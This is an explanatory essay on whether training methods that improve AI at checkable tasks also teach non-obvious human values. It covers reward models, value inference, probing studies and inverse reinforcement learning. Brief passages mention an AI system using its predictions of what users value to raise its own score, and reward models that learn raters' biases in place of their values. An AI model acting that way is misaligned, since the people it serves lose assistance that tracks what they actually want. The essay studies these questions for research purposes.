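# Do methods that make AI better at narrow tasks also teach it non-obvious human values?

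## What the question asks and the terms it needs

Value learning is the study of how an AI system can work out what people care about, including things they have never told it. Developers have made AI systems far better at mathematics, programming and other tasks with a clear score, but researchers disagree about whether the same methods also teach human values. A hypothetical example from *Deep Value Benchmark* (Ashkinaze, Shen and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the dispute. A healthcare assistant observes a patient choosing doctors. She keeps picking those who take time to explain her treatment options, even when that means a longer wait for an appointment. By coincidence, they all practise family medicine.

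The assistant could draw either of two lessons from this record. One is that she values a say in her own care, so it should recommend doctors of any specialty who explain things well. The other is that she likes family doctors, so it should recommend only those, which may steer her away from a specialist who would serve her better. Both lessons fit every choice she has made so far. They lead to different recommendations only when she faces a new kind of choice, such as one between a cardiologist who explains everything and a family doctor who rushes.

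The doctors' specialty is a surface pattern, a feature that goes along with a person's choices but is not the reason for them. Researchers call it underdetermination when the same evidence fits several sets of values equally well. More evidence of the same kind does not resolve it, so twenty more bookings with talkative family doctors would not help the assistant tell which set is hers. The assistant needs to do value inference, which means working out from evidence what she cares about without her saying so.

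### The methods

A capability method is a training or prompting method that developers adopt because it raises scores on tasks with a known scoring rule. Most current systems combine several of these methods, which differ widely in how much they draw on what people want.

In pretraining, the first stage of training, developers feed a model enormous amounts of text and adjust its weights, the strengths of its internal connections, so that it gets better at predicting the next word or fragment of a word. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, this involves billions or trillions of examples and takes weeks or months. The result is a base model, which does little except continue text. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, gives an example from a large base model, Llama 3.1 405B. When given the opening "The president of the united states in 2006 was",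 it supplied George W. Bush and then ran on into the governor of Florida, an executive order and a convention on plant varieties.

Supervised fine-tuning trains a base model to answer questions. The model still learns to predict the next piece of text, but the text now consists of carefully prepared questions and answers. This works well where someone can write a good answer for the model to copy.

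Often it is easier to judge an answer than to write one, and there may be no single right answer at all. Lambert's example is a pair of short poems about an optimistic goldfish: a reader can prefer one, but nobody can mark the other wrong. For such cases developers collect comparisons. People look at two answers to the same prompt and pick the better one, and developers use these picks to train a reward model, which scores outputs by how much people would prefer them. The usual formula, the Bradley–Terry model, ties scores to choices. If two answers have scores r₁ and r₂, the probability that a person prefers the first is

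exp(r₁) / (exp(r₁) + exp(r₂)).

If two answers have equal scores, a person is predicted to be equally likely to prefer either one, and a one-point lead gives the higher-scoring answer about a 73% chance of being preferred. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, the language model writes many answers, the reward model scores them, and the training algorithm adjusts the language model's weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. Developers usually add a penalty for drifting too far from the starting model.

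Human feedback differs from other capability methods because its main use is to fit a model's style and manner to what people like; Lambert credits it with only a smaller gain in capability. It also draws most directly on what people want, but it captures little of it, since a comparison records which answer someone picked and leaves out why. Lambert describes the resulting reward as at best a proxy that reduces many dimensions of preference to a single number. He also notes that the word "value" causes confusion, because it means a numerical estimate of future reward in reinforcement learning and a moral or ethical principle in discussions of AI alignment. A system can estimate future reward very well without having learned why the patient waits longer for certain doctors.

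Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards replaces the reward model with a program that checks the answer. For example, a model asked for the sum of all primes below 20 gets a reward of 1 if its final answer is 77 and 0 otherwise. For code, the check is usually a set of tests, such as whether a Fibonacci function returns 55 for the tenth number. Training samples several answers to each question, adjusts the weights to make the correct ones more likely, and repeats, sometimes hundreds or thousands of times on the same problems. Lambert finds it remarkable that the model also improves on new questions, and even in some domains it wasn't trained on. A large part of the dispute is whether those domains include human values.

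Two more methods operate while a system is in use. In in-context learning, the model picks up a pattern from examples in the prompt, with no change to its weights. Dherin, Munn and colleagues (2025) note in *Learning without training* that this works even for patterns that were absent from the training data. The healthcare assistant would learn this way if someone pasted the patient's booking history into its prompt. In step-by-step reasoning, the model writes out intermediate steps, known as a chain of thought, before it answers. Asked how many apples a cafeteria has if it starts with 23, uses 20 and buys 6, it first writes that 3 are left and then adds the 6. Users once had to prompt models with worked examples to get this behavior, but developers now train models to do it, largely with verifiable rewards.

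These methods have gone very far on checkable tasks. *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026) records that on 20 November 2026 the mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof, found with Anthropic's model Claude, of the Riemann hypothesis, the 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. The proof fills 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. A day later, the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it as correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

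No such checker exists for the patient's reasons. Asking her is the closest substitute, but for many values even her answer is not conclusive.

### What makes a value non-obvious

A non-obvious value is something a person cares about that an observer can't see directly in her instructions or choices. Values can be non-obvious for different reasons, and some are much harder to infer than others.

Often the person has never mentioned the value. Arbital's *Ambitious vs. narrow value learning* gives two examples from the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano. Someone asks for an appointment on Tuesday but doesn't say that she would hate to inconvenience anybody. A programmer asks for a bug fix and takes for granted that the fix should not create new bugs. The patient probably belongs here too, because she could have explained her choice of doctors if the assistant had asked.

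Behaviour can also mislead us about what people value. A man who sincerely wants to learn the piano may spend most evenings on his phone, and a system that measured his values by hours spent would rank the phone above the piano. Christiano lists the gap between what people really want to pursue and what they enjoy in the moment as one place where human answers are often inconsistent. Lambert warns against treating implicit signals, such as time spent on a page, as measures of preference without asking how the measurement interacts with the setting in which developers collect it.

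People settle some values only after reflection. Ashkinaze and colleagues borrow the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's distinction between what people want and what they "want to want" once they have thought about it. For example, a person asked how much of her income to give to strangers may name one figure at first and another after reading about a famine, and she might defend neither after a month's thought. Christiano suggests we might define how good an outcome is by the judgement a person would reach after extensive deliberation. Even a long log of quick answers does not contain that judgement, although it may contain clues to it.

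There are also situations nobody has faced. Christiano mentions population ethics (how to weigh the lives of people who may or may not come to exist), which kinds of creature deserve concern, and technologies no one has foreseen. Rohin Shah, another alignment researcher, argues in *What is narrow value learning?* that people have not yet developed criteria for judging such cases. If he is right, there may be no settled opinion for a system to discover, however much evidence it has. Doing well would then mean helping people form an opinion, or extending their existing views in a way they would accept. A capability method might therefore make a system very good at inferring unspoken wishes about appointments without giving any reason to trust it with population ethics.

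### Narrow and ambitious value learning

Researchers draw roughly this distinction between narrow and ambitious value learning. Narrow value learning means learning a person's immediate aims and working preferences within a familiar domain. Ambitious value learning means learning what a person ultimately wants, well enough to judge situations nobody has encountered.

Christiano treats the two as ends of a spectrum. At the ambitious end, a system has learned its user's long-term preferences so well that it could keep pursuing them after her death or, if humanity disappeared, rebuild the kind of civilisation people would want. While she is alive, it might spend months or years doing things she would never have chosen, because they serve what she really wants. At the narrow end, a system learns what she is trying to do now and corrects only mistakes she would recognise as mistakes. He thinks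 narrow learning can achieve more than it first appears to.

Shah instead defines narrow value learning by behaviour. The system must do what people want within some domain, but it isn't expected to do so elsewhere. Imitating a human supervisor therefore qualifies, even if the system contains no explicit representation of anyone's preferences. Under Christiano's definition, the system must learn people's aims. When a commenter pointed this out, Shah agreed that the definitions differ but thought they described the same thing, since a sufficiently good imitator would have to learn people's aims anyway. He also ranks narrow systems by the breadth of their domain. An algorithm that learns someone's taste in food is very specific, one that learns her life goals and helps her reach them is very general, and one that behaved well on every possible input would resemble ambitious value learning.

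The disagreement affects what counts as success. Suppose the assistant copies the patient's past bookings, and she never needs anyone except the same few family doctors. The assistant has succeeded by Shah's definition, but it may have failed by Christiano's, because it doesn't understand what she wanted. The first referral to a cardiologist could reveal that.

### Recognising, inferring and acting on a value

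People who argue over whether a system "has learned" a value often have different abilities in mind. If someone tells the assistant that the patient wants a say in her care and asks which of two doctors would suit her, the assistant only has to recognise the value in a description. If it receives her booking history with no explanation, it has to infer the value. When it makes the booking, it has to act on the value, even if the clinic's software rewards it for filling empty slots with whoever is free.

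A system can recognise values without being able to infer them. Ashkinaze and colleagues tested language models from 2024 and 2025 and found them highly accurate at matching options to values when the prompt named the values. When the same models had to work out the value from past choices, they followed it over the surface pattern only 30% of the time. A system may also predict accurately what its user cares about but use the prediction for some other end, such as raising its own score. Good behaviour can come about without inference, through imitation or because someone wrote the right instruction. An ethics exam mostly measures recognition, so even a perfect mark would not show what the assistant would infer from the booking history or which doctor it would book.

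### Four views

Researchers have given four main answers to whether capability methods teach non-obvious values. Some hold that a system picks up human values as a by-product of learning to predict people, because the text it trains on is full of people wanting things, regretting them and explaining themselves. Others object that a system cannot infer values from any amount of behaviour without a human model, meaning an assumption about how values, beliefs and mistakes together produce what a person does. Defenders of the narrow approach reply that a system may only need to learn people's immediate aims, since people can then use its help to work out the rest for themselves. Others think training corrects mistaken beliefs but not mistaken values, because a false belief eventually leads to wrong answers and a lower score, while a system with the wrong values can score as well as one with the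 right ones.

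## The view that systems learn human values by learning to predict people

A model in pretraining might have to continue a patient's letter complaining that her doctor never let her finish a sentence. It will predict the next words better if it has learned something about what patients want from doctors. The same applies to novels, reviews, court judgments and advice columns, because most text comes from people who want, approve of or regret something.

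Several researchers conclude that a system good enough at predicting people will learn their values. They reason that predicting human text requires a model of what its writers want and approve of, and that examples are abundant because people discuss their values all the time. They also think values are simpler than much else that a capable system has to learn. In their view, the system learns human values as a by-product of pretraining, and light further training can make it act in line with them.

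### Why a predictor might form a concept of values

The alignment researcher John Wentworth gave an early version of the argument in *Alignment By Default* (2020). He first considers a simulation of every molecule in a group of people. It could predict everything they did, so it would have to contain their values, but the part that held them would be very hard to find. Without finding that part, nobody could tell another system what to pursue. It would also be very hard to find the trees in a molecular simulation of a forest, yet neural networks trained only for prediction often have a single neuron, or a simple pattern across a few neurons, that responds to trees.

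Wentworth's explanation is that "tree" is a natural abstraction, a concept that summarises the features of an object that matter far away from it. The position of one molecule in the bark makes no difference to someone across the field, because noise in between wipes out its effect. A network doesn't have the capacity to track every molecule, so it represents the tree instead.

Wentworth thinks "human" is a natural abstraction, as "tree" is, and that people have values in roughly the way trees have branching patterns. Human values look like a poor candidate for a natural abstraction, since evolution put them together from rules of thumb that happened to help our ancestors reproduce. Wentworth replies that trees are just as messy inside, and the concept of a tree is still useful. He gave about a 70% chance that a broad class of predictive systems would end up with a simple internal representation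 of human values.

This reasoning is more convincing for values that affect much of what people write. A model is more likely to learn a concept that improves many predictions, and knowing that people want to be treated with respect helps predict text throughout a novel. A value that few people hold, or that rarely changes what anyone writes, helps far less, so the argument gives little reason to expect a model to represent it. This is probably true of many non-obvious values.

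Beren Millidge, another AI researcher, makes a bolder claim in *Alignment Likely Generalizes Further Than Capabilities* (2024). He expects a system's ability to judge outcomes to carry over to new situations better than its ability to bring them about. He thinks values are computationally fairly simple, and that a model learns them almost as a by-product of building a general picture of the world.

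As evidence, he says that the reward model in reinforcement learning from human feedback is often a small component attached to a much larger model, and that developers have never had to put serious effort into it. He adds that checking a proof is easier than finding one, that young children know what they want well before they can get it, and that adults criticise outcomes far more often than they improve them. He also argues that a system unsure how good an outcome would be can usually do fine by assuming it is bad, but a system unsure how to act has no such safe default.

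Millidge's evidence that acting is harder than understanding is partly out of date. It included the struggles of AI agents in 2024, but in November 2026 the Lean and Mathlib communities certified the proof of the Riemann hypothesis that Levent Alpöge had found with Claude. The comparison with proofs is also doubtful because a proof is easy to check only when mathematicians have agreed on the rules beforehand, and no such rules exist for the patient's reasons. Children know what they themselves want, while an AI system has to learn what somebody else wants. The small size of reward models does suggest that a large model already contains much of what is needed to predict people's choices, but the patient's bookings show that a choice can fit more than one value.

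### From knowing values to acting on them

In the last step of the argument, Wentworth imagines developers training a predictive model further on data about what people want. Such data are always a proxy for what they want. For example, raters might prefer confident answers even when a hesitant one would serve them better. A model trained on their ratings could learn the raters' habits in detail, but it could also score well by using the concept of human values it already has. Wentworth hopes it would use that concept, because doing so is easier, and so end up with better values than the ratings reflect.

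This works only if the data are good enough to indicate human values but too noisy for the system to gain by modelling the raters instead. Wentworth conceded that data may never meet both conditions. He gave this step a 10–20% chance of success if the system does have a simple representation of values, and gave the whole path about a 10% chance in the short term. His main worry was that developers would select systems for appearing to work. He was fairly optimistic that prediction would produce knowledge of human values, and most of his pessimism concerned what a system would do with that knowledge.

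In *Learning Human-like Representations to Enable Learning Human Values*, Wynn, Sucholutsky and Griffiths (2024) tested an idea close to Wentworth's. They gave simple learning agents a fixed measure of how similar various actions are, based on the judgements of people or of language models. At each of 1,000 steps, an agent chose among ten actions drawn from a pool of 50, and its reward reflected how people had rated the chosen action. Agents whose similarity measure was closer to the human one learned the ratings faster, chose fewer harmful actions while learning, and did better on actions they hadn't encountered before. So a little training can teach a system a lot if it already represents the world as people do, but Wynn and colleagues warn that many modern models do not.

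Results from language models are mixed. In *Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models*, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues at OpenAI (2026) rewarded beneficial traits in realistic scenarios and saw improvements on dozens of benchmarks, including in domains outside the training. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* reports weaker results from training models on extra documents about aligned or misaligned AI. The documents affected behaviour in situations close to those they described, but on tests where the models had to carry out tasks, they were indistinguishable from a model that had never seen the documents.

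*Alignment Pretraining* (2026) reports that descriptions of AI in the training text make models more or less aligned, and that later training weakens this effect but doesn't remove it. A model that learns human values from its training text may therefore also pick up expectations, some of them bad, about how AI systems behave.

### What older arguments had predicted

Matthew Barnett's essay *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* (2023) uses the behaviour of GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, to reassess older warnings about AI from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). Researchers there had long argued that aligning advanced AI would be extremely hard. One of them, Eliezer Yudkowsky, described a genie that is asked to get someone's mother out of a burning building and takes the wish literally, moving her away from the building without keeping her alive.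 His colleague Nate Soares used the example of the enchanted broom in Disney's *Fantasia*, which keeps filling a cauldron until the room floods.

Barnett thinks GPT-4 would rarely make such mistakes. It generally did what he meant rather than what he literally said, and it gave reasonable answers to ethical questions. He argues that MIRI had considered it hard to write down a function that distinguishes good outcomes from bad ones, and that developers could now get something close to one by asking a language model. He doesn't claim that GPT-4 cared about human values, or that MIRI had expected advanced AI to misunderstand them. Yudkowsky replied that he had never expected predicting human judgements to be the hard part, an objection that belongs to the fourth view.

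Barnett's observation is strong evidence that models learn common-sense values. A genie that rescues the mother alive has inferred something the wish left out, which older programs could not do. But almost everyone would infer the same thing. Barnett's standard is the judgement of ordinary people, and he treats what people would want after ideal reflection as an aspiration rather than a minimum. A model could meet his standard and still be no help with values that people settle only after long thought.

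### Evidence from inside models

For years researchers assumed they would have to teach models morality, and they built large datasets to do so or to measure how well it had worked. ETHICS contains more than 130,000 short scenarios covering justice, duty, virtue, utility and everyday morality. The Delphi project set out to build a model that gives moral judgements, using the Commonsense Norm Bank, a collection of about 1.7 million judgements from crowdworkers. Researchers now use both datasets mainly to measure what models learn without such teaching.

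Alizadeh, Gilardi and Samei (2026), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Moral Values from Language Models*, used them in this way on four base models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. Their method, Internal Coherence Maximization, never shows the model a human label. It starts with a few scenarios labelled at random, then repeatedly proposes new labels and mostly keeps those that raise a score. The score rises when the model can predict each label from the others, and falls when labels contradict each other.

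For all four models, the resulting labels agreed with human ones at least 81% of the time on a sample from the Norm Bank. Llama 3.1 8B had scored barely above chance when asked directly. On everyday morality in ETHICS, Mistral 7B rose from 67% to 96%. This is good evidence that pretraining leaves models with many ordinary moral distinctions, even when they do poorly on direct questions.

The results were weakest for the utilitarian items, where Mistral reached only 60%. In these items, the model has to choose the more pleasant of two situations. For example, a child either giggles through a game of hide and seek or is tired out enough by it to nap without whining. Alizadeh and colleagues attribute the difficulty to having to weigh consequences. They also note that the method seems to work only for concepts that are already prominent in the model. If the most coherent way to sort a set of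 choices is by a surface pattern, nothing in the method would favour sorting them by the value behind them.

The scenarios also favour obvious values. ETHICS excludes ambiguous items, often by requiring four of five annotators to agree. Its longer everyday cases come from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask strangers whether they were in the wrong, which is the kind of text that models see in pretraining.

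Other researchers look inside models using probes. A probe is a simple classifier trained to predict some property of a text from the numbers a model computes while processing it. In *When Probing Accuracy Saturates, Fragility Resolves*, Reblitz-Richardson (2026) trained probes on OLMo-2 1B, a small open model with 37 saved copies from early in its training. The probes were trained to distinguish moral from neutral sentences in 240 pairs such as "She betrayed the woman" and "She greeted the woman".

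Average accuracy reached about 95% after 4,000 training steps and then levelled off. By that point the model had seen roughly 8 billion tokens (words or word fragments), compared with about 2.2 trillion for the finished model. The probe could also read moral content from the model's earliest layer. However, a classifier that saw only which words occurred, with no language model, reached 86%, so much of what the probe picks up may be loaded words such as "betrayed" rather than moral knowledge.

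To rule this out, Reblitz-Richardson wrote 200 pairs in which the moral judgement depends on context. In one, a woman lies to her parents either to protect her younger brother or to humiliate him. Average accuracy on these pairs levelled off at only 77%. In a harder test, Reblitz-Richardson trained the probe on three types of sentence and tried it on a fourth that shared almost none of the deciding words. The probe scored 85% on the finished model, against 60% for a classifier that saw only the words. The model therefore combines an action with its motive or target, and most of this ability appeared within the first 9,000 training steps.

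Probe accuracy is weak evidence of how a model acquired its knowledge. Reblitz-Richardson gave copies of an early version of the model extra training on fables and fairy tales, on repeated statements such as "Stealing is wrong", or on the works of Darwin. After this training, probe accuracy was 74% or 75% for every copy. Probes on the copy trained on repeated moral statements failed with less random noise than probes on the other copies, but this difference was small after a correction for the scale of the model's internal numbers.

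A follow-up paper, *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026), calls detecting moral content "a low bar" and asks whether models also distinguish between kinds of moral concern. Separate probes for six concerns, including care, fairness and loyalty, pointed in distinct but related directions inside the model. These directions showed no sign of the grouping that moral psychology predicts, but with only six concerns the test could not have reached the usual threshold for significance. Probes also detected the conflict in dilemmas, such as a nurse giving a dying patient an unapproved painkiller because following protocol would mean hours more agony. Detecting the conflict does not show how the patient or the nurse would want to resolve it.

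In *BACH-V*, Zhang, Kang and colleagues (2026) report the result closest to unstated values. They trained probes for ten values, such as curiosity and equality, on abstract descriptions of each value, then applied the probes to concrete stories. One story, which never uses the word "curiosity", describes children who find a hidden diary in an attic and spend hours deciphering it. Across six models, the probe for the value a story illustrated responded more strongly than the others. When the researchers strengthened a value's direction inside a model, the model's choices shifted, for example towards a treasure hunt over a piano lesson.

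So models can connect a named value to behaviour that expresses it. However, most of the six models had already been further trained as chat assistants, so the study can't show how much of this ability came from pretraining alone. GPT-4o wrote all the abstract descriptions and many of the stories, which may make the values easier to spot than they are in real life. The stories also display their values fairly openly. For example, children who spend hours on a diary are plainly curious. It would be harder to tell why a patient keeps booking the same kind of doctor, because several motives could explain it.

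### From obvious values to unstated ones

The patient's booking history consists of names, dates and specialties, so a probe for moral language would find nothing in it. A model can know very well what people value in general and still fail to find the reason behind such a record, as the 30% result from Ashkinaze and colleagues suggests.

Text is also a biased record of what people care about. People write to persuade, to impress and to fit in, and they leave out what they take for granted. Someone who wants to learn the piano may never write about it. In the discussion of Barnett's essay, one critic said a language model learns a model of "human discourse about morality". The critic added that some values people would want in a very powerful AI, such as a preference for low-impact actions, play no part in everyday life and so don't appear in the training data. Another commenter answered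 that people do write about such ideas. Both may be right, since a model can learn to discuss a value from a few thousand pages without learning how anyone would apply it.

Defenders can reply that a model can't predict people well by taking them at their word. In a novel, a man may praise his job in the first chapter and resign in the third, and a reader who believed him would not expect him to resign. Diaries, apologies and letters of regret often record what someone said, what they did and what they later wished they had done. Training a model to predict such text rewards it for detecting where these differ.

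Alizadeh and colleagues offer a hint that models learn the difference between how people behave and what they aspire to. They tested whether models would affirm basic human rights for 213 groups of people. The models made fewer errors on statements that a group "should have" a right than on statements that the group has it. Some of the apparent errors may have been accurate, since many people lack those rights.

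A further reply concerns the patient herself. By Bayes' rule, the odds between two explanations after seeing some evidence are

odds before the evidence × (probability of the evidence under the first explanation ÷ its probability under the second).

If both explanations of her bookings predict them equally well, the fraction is 1 and the odds stay where the assistant's pretraining set them. Suppose it learned from text that patients wait for a doctor who explains things four times as often as they wait for one in a particular specialty. After twenty more such bookings, it would still favour the first reason by four to one, and it would be right for most patients. Knowledge gained from prediction can therefore help with non-obvious values even when the person's own behaviour doesn't show which explanation is correct.

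It helps least with people whose values are unusual. A patient who does care about family medicine would get the wrong recommendation, and the system would never learn of the mistake from her bookings. Prediction also requires modeling people's lapses along with their values. To forecast how the would-be pianist will spend his evenings, a system has to represent how strongly his phone tempts him at least as accurately as his wish to play, and it can forecast perfectly without identifying which of the two he really cares about.

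## The view that behaviour cannot reveal values without assumptions about human error

A man who wants to learn the piano but spends his evenings on his phone is a hard case for any system that learns values from behaviour. To work out what he cares about, the system has to decide which evenings were lapses, and a record of how he spent them doesn't show this.

Some researchers think this difficulty affects every inference from behaviour to values. To make the inference, a system needs a model of how people act on their values, including the mistakes they make. If that model is wrong, the system can get the values wrong however much data it has. The case for this view comes mainly from inverse reinforcement learning, the study of how to infer people's goals from their actions, and from a theorem about the limits of such inference.

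### Inferring rewards from actions

In ordinary reinforcement learning, developers supply a reward and the system works out how to act. In inverse reinforcement learning, the system observes someone acting and works out which reward would explain the actions. Steinhardt and Evans, two machine learning researchers, give the example of a system that learns from an expert driver. It records the state of the car at each moment and what the driver does with the controls. It then looks for a reward function R, a rule that assigns a number to each action in each state, under which the driving makes sense. By Bayes' rule, the probability of a reward function after the observations is proportional to

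P(R) × P(a₁ | s₁, R) × P(a₂ | s₂, R) × …

Here P(R) is how plausible the reward function was beforehand. Each other factor is the probability that a driver with that reward function would take the observed action a in state s.

The system can't calculate those factors without a human model, which is an assumption about how people turn wants into actions. The earliest algorithms assumed that the expert acted optimally. Most later ones assume noisy rationality, meaning people choose better options more often but make random mistakes.

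Copying the driver would be simpler, but a system that only copies can't outperform the driver and may fail on unfamiliar roads. A system with an accurate model of the driver's goal can search for a better way to achieve it.

Researchers already knew that several reward functions can explain the same actions. For example, doubling every reward doesn't change which action is best, so that ambiguity is harmless. Observing someone in too few settings also leaves several reward functions possible, as with the patient whose doctors all practise family medicine. Watching her choose among cardiologists as well would help to narrow them down. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, described an ambiguity that remains even when the observer knows what a person would do in every possible setting.

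### The planner and the reward

Armstrong and Mindermann divide a person into two parts. The reward function R represents what she wants. The planner p turns those wants into behaviour, and it contains all her rationality, biases and mistakes. The result is a policy π, a rule that gives her action in every situation:

p(R) = π

They then assume that the observing system knows π perfectly, so it can predict everything she would do and has nothing more to learn from watching her. It still has to recover R. Their first theorem is that, for any policy and any reward function, some planner produces that policy from that reward function. The one-line proof is to choose the planner that produces π whatever reward function it receives. Behaviour alone therefore cannot rule out any reward function.

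This matters once the system acts on its guess. Its regret is the gap between the best result it could have achieved, as measured by the person's true reward function, and the result it did achieve. Armstrong and Mindermann apply a theorem by Tom Everitt and colleagues, which implies that no policy is safe for a system with so little information about the reward function. For any policy, there is some reward function under which the system's regret is at least half of the worst possible regret.

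So far this is unsurprising, since no learning method works without assumptions. Researchers usually deal with such results by preferring simple explanations (Occam's razor). The paper's main contribution is an argument that this preference doesn't help here.

The argument starts from three absurd explanations that fit anyone's behaviour. Suppose a woman drops a plate. In the fully rational explanation, her reward function gives 1 to whatever she does in each situation and 0 to everything else, and her planner picks the action with the highest reward, so she wanted to drop the plate. In the indifferent explanation, her reward function is zero everywhere, and her planner produces her behaviour regardless. In the anti-rational explanation, her reward function gives −1 to whatever she does and her planner always picks the worst option, so she dropped the plate because it was what she least wanted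 to do.

Armstrong and Mindermann measure the complexity of an explanation by the length of the shortest computer program that generates it. An explanation pairs a planner with a reward function, and running the planner on the reward function produces the policy, so no explanation can be much shorter than the policy itself. Each of the three absurd explanations consists of the policy plus a few lines of code, so all are close to this minimum length. In a talk about the result, Armstrong said that the simplest explanations of human behaviour tend to be ones in which people are fully rational, so that every decision in our lives was the best we could have made.

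The same method can reverse the values in any sensible explanation of behaviour. Reversing the sign of the true reward function and adding an instruction for the planner to reverse it back leaves the behaviour identical and makes the program only slightly longer. Simplicity therefore gives almost no reason to conclude that a person wants one thing rather than its exact opposite.

The last step is Armstrong and Mindermann's conjecture that an explanation people would accept is much more complex than the absurd ones, because it has to include facts about bias that the policy doesn't determine. For example, irrelevant numbers influence what people will pay for goods, and a full account would have to state how large this bias is and why it seems stronger for chocolate than for wine. People from different cultures also disagree about what counts as rational, and the same person may change her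 mind after hearing an argument.

A reviewer for NeurIPS, the conference that published the paper in 2018, called the assumption behind this step strong and unjustified, but the authors' reply later convinced the reviewer. Another reviewer objected that the paper makes strong claims about human behaviour without any experiments on people. This objection somewhat weakens the case for the conjecture but doesn't affect the theorem, which holds for any agent.

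### Cake or salad

The theorem concerns people who always do the same thing in the same situation, but the problem is just as clear with choices that vary. Suppose a woman chooses between cake and salad at lunch and picks cake 80% of the time. Under noisy rationality,

P(cake) = 1 / (1 + e^(−βΔ))

where Δ is how much more she values cake than salad, and β is how reliably her choices follow her values. If β is large, she nearly always picks what she values more. If it is 0, she picks at random, and if it is negative, she tends to pick what she values less.

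Setting the probability to 0.8 gives e^(−βΔ) = 0.25, so βΔ = ln 4 ≈ 1.386. Her lunch choices determine only this product, not β or Δ separately.

| Assumption about her choices | β | Δ | What she values | Predicted share of cake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| They follow her values fairly well | 1 | 1.386 | Cake | 80% |
| They follow her values loosely | 0.5 | 2.773 | Cake, twice as strongly | 80% |
| They go against her values | −1 | −1.386 | Salad | 80% |
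| They are a habit unrelated to her values | – | Any number | Unknown | 80% |

Every row of the table gives the same probability, 0.8⁸ × 0.2², or about 0.0067, to a particular sequence of ten lunches, eight with cake and two with salad. Observing that sequence therefore doesn't change the relative odds of the rows, and neither would observing ten thousand more lunches. A better predictor would come closer to 80%, but this would not distinguish between the four rows, because they all give that figure.

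The rows imply different ways to help her. If only one slice is left, and another diner would lose 2 units on the same scale by going without it, the slice should go to the other diner under the first row and to her under the second. Under the third row, the kindest thing might be to put the cake out of sight. A negative β describes familiar behaviour, such as that of someone on a diet who gives in four days out of five.

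Watching her in more situations adds detail but doesn't remove the problem. Suppose she picks cake 80% of the time when tired and 20% when rested. She may value salad but lose resolve when tired, or she may value cake but worry too much about what colleagues think when rested. Most of us would favour the first explanation, but we would be relying on knowledge about tiredness that isn't in her lunch record.

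Developers make a similar assumption when they train a reward model with the Bradley–Terry formula, which is the cake formula with β set to 1 for everyone. They assume that raters make random mistakes but tend to choose what they value. The reward model therefore treats a systematic bias, such as a preference for confident answers, as something the raters value.

### Why a perfect predictor is not enough

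In *The easy goal inference problem is still hard*, Christiano supposes that we have unlimited data and computing power, including a complete table of what a person would do after any sequence of observations. The remaining task is to extract from the table any reasonable approximation to what the person wants. He thinks researchers have made very little progress on this, and that it would be hard even if the person were simple and lived in a toy universe.

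Christiano's argument depends on the premise that people want advanced AI to make better decisions than human experts. In most machine learning, a more accurate model is a better one. But a system that acts on a perfectly accurate model of a person will do exactly what she would have done, mistakes included. To do better, it needs a way to identify which parts of her behaviour to discard, and a more accurate model of her behaviour doesn't provide one. For this reason, he calls the model of human error "the main affair" rather than an afterthought.

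He doubts that describing human error will be any easier than describing human behaviour as a whole. Our decisions come from a messy combination of processes that evolution shaped for reproduction. If someone found a principled answer to what the brain is optimising, he thinks it would most likely be something like reproductive success, which nobody wants an assistant to pursue. Cognitive science might also show that the question has no well-defined answer.

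Christiano makes an exception for narrow domains. When people drive from one place to another, they behave roughly rationally, and a simple model of their errors is close enough. He doesn't expect such a model to work for designing a city or running a company. Inverse reinforcement learning can succeed in practice despite the theorem when the assumptions it needs are nearly true, as they are for driving.

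### How wrong human models mislead

Steinhardt and Evans describe what happens when a system's model of human behaviour is wrong. If someone walks to a café without knowing it has closed, a system that assumes she knew will infer that she wanted a walk. If someone keeps forgetting a password, a system that doesn't account for forgetting will infer that he likes resetting it.

They also simulated a woman who has nine days to write a paper and leaves it until the last one. Finishing early is slightly better, so a perfectly rational person would either write it on the first day or never write it. One system assumed that she was rational apart from random noise. As she put the work off for six days, each day's data made it more confident, until it was very sure, wrongly, that she didn't care about the paper. When she finally wrote it, the system attributed the whole sequence to noise, and its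 estimate returned to roughly where it had started. Another system allowed for the possibility that she gave too much weight to immediate effort, and it never became confident that she didn't care.

Training for accuracy can favour the wrong explanation. Suppose a student does 99 days of boring work to reach a goal on day 100. A system that models him as enjoying boring work will predict his actions correctly 99% of the time. A system with the true explanation could get all 100 days right, but a small error in how it models his plan may bring it below 99%. Steinhardt and Evans think it is reasonable to reply that a system that correctly modelled his goal would also predict finer details, such as which chapters he reads. But they warn that simpler models have predicted better than more realistic ones before.

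A capable predictor might correct such mistakes. For example, the café visitor turns round at the door, which a lover of walks would have no reason to do. Correction is harder in their last example, in which Bob, a long-term smoker, would go on smoking even if an effective treatment existed, perhaps because he is in denial about the risks. The theory that he values smoking accurately predicts his behaviour in a wide range of situations, including ones nobody has observed. People who know about addiction may still judge that he doesn't value it, and they would not want an assistant to offer him cigarettes. Testing a system's predictions in unfamiliar situations would not reveal this error.

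### How much a system has to assume

Armstrong and Mindermann leave open the possibility of learning values. They point out that people constantly judge what others want and where they go wrong, and that these judgements often agree. People must therefore share what the paper calls normative assumptions, beliefs about what others are likely to want and what counts as a mistake. A system can't learn these assumptions from observation alone, but developers might be able to supply them. How practical that is depends largely on how many the system needs.

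Very few assumptions are needed to rule out the absurd explanations. If we assume that the woman's choices depend on her values and that β is positive, we can rule out the last two rows of the table. But these assumptions also rule out the explanation that she is a dieter acting against her values. To allow for that explanation, the system has to know when people act against their own values, which requires a great deal of knowledge about temptation, habit, fatigue and self-deception.

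*Learning human preferences* (Armstrong, 2020) gives an optimistic and a pessimistic answer. In the optimistic case, developers label a few examples of biases and preferences, and the system generalises from them. It can then use psychology papers, encyclopaedias and novels as evidence about what people want, because it has learned what their writers mean by wanting something.

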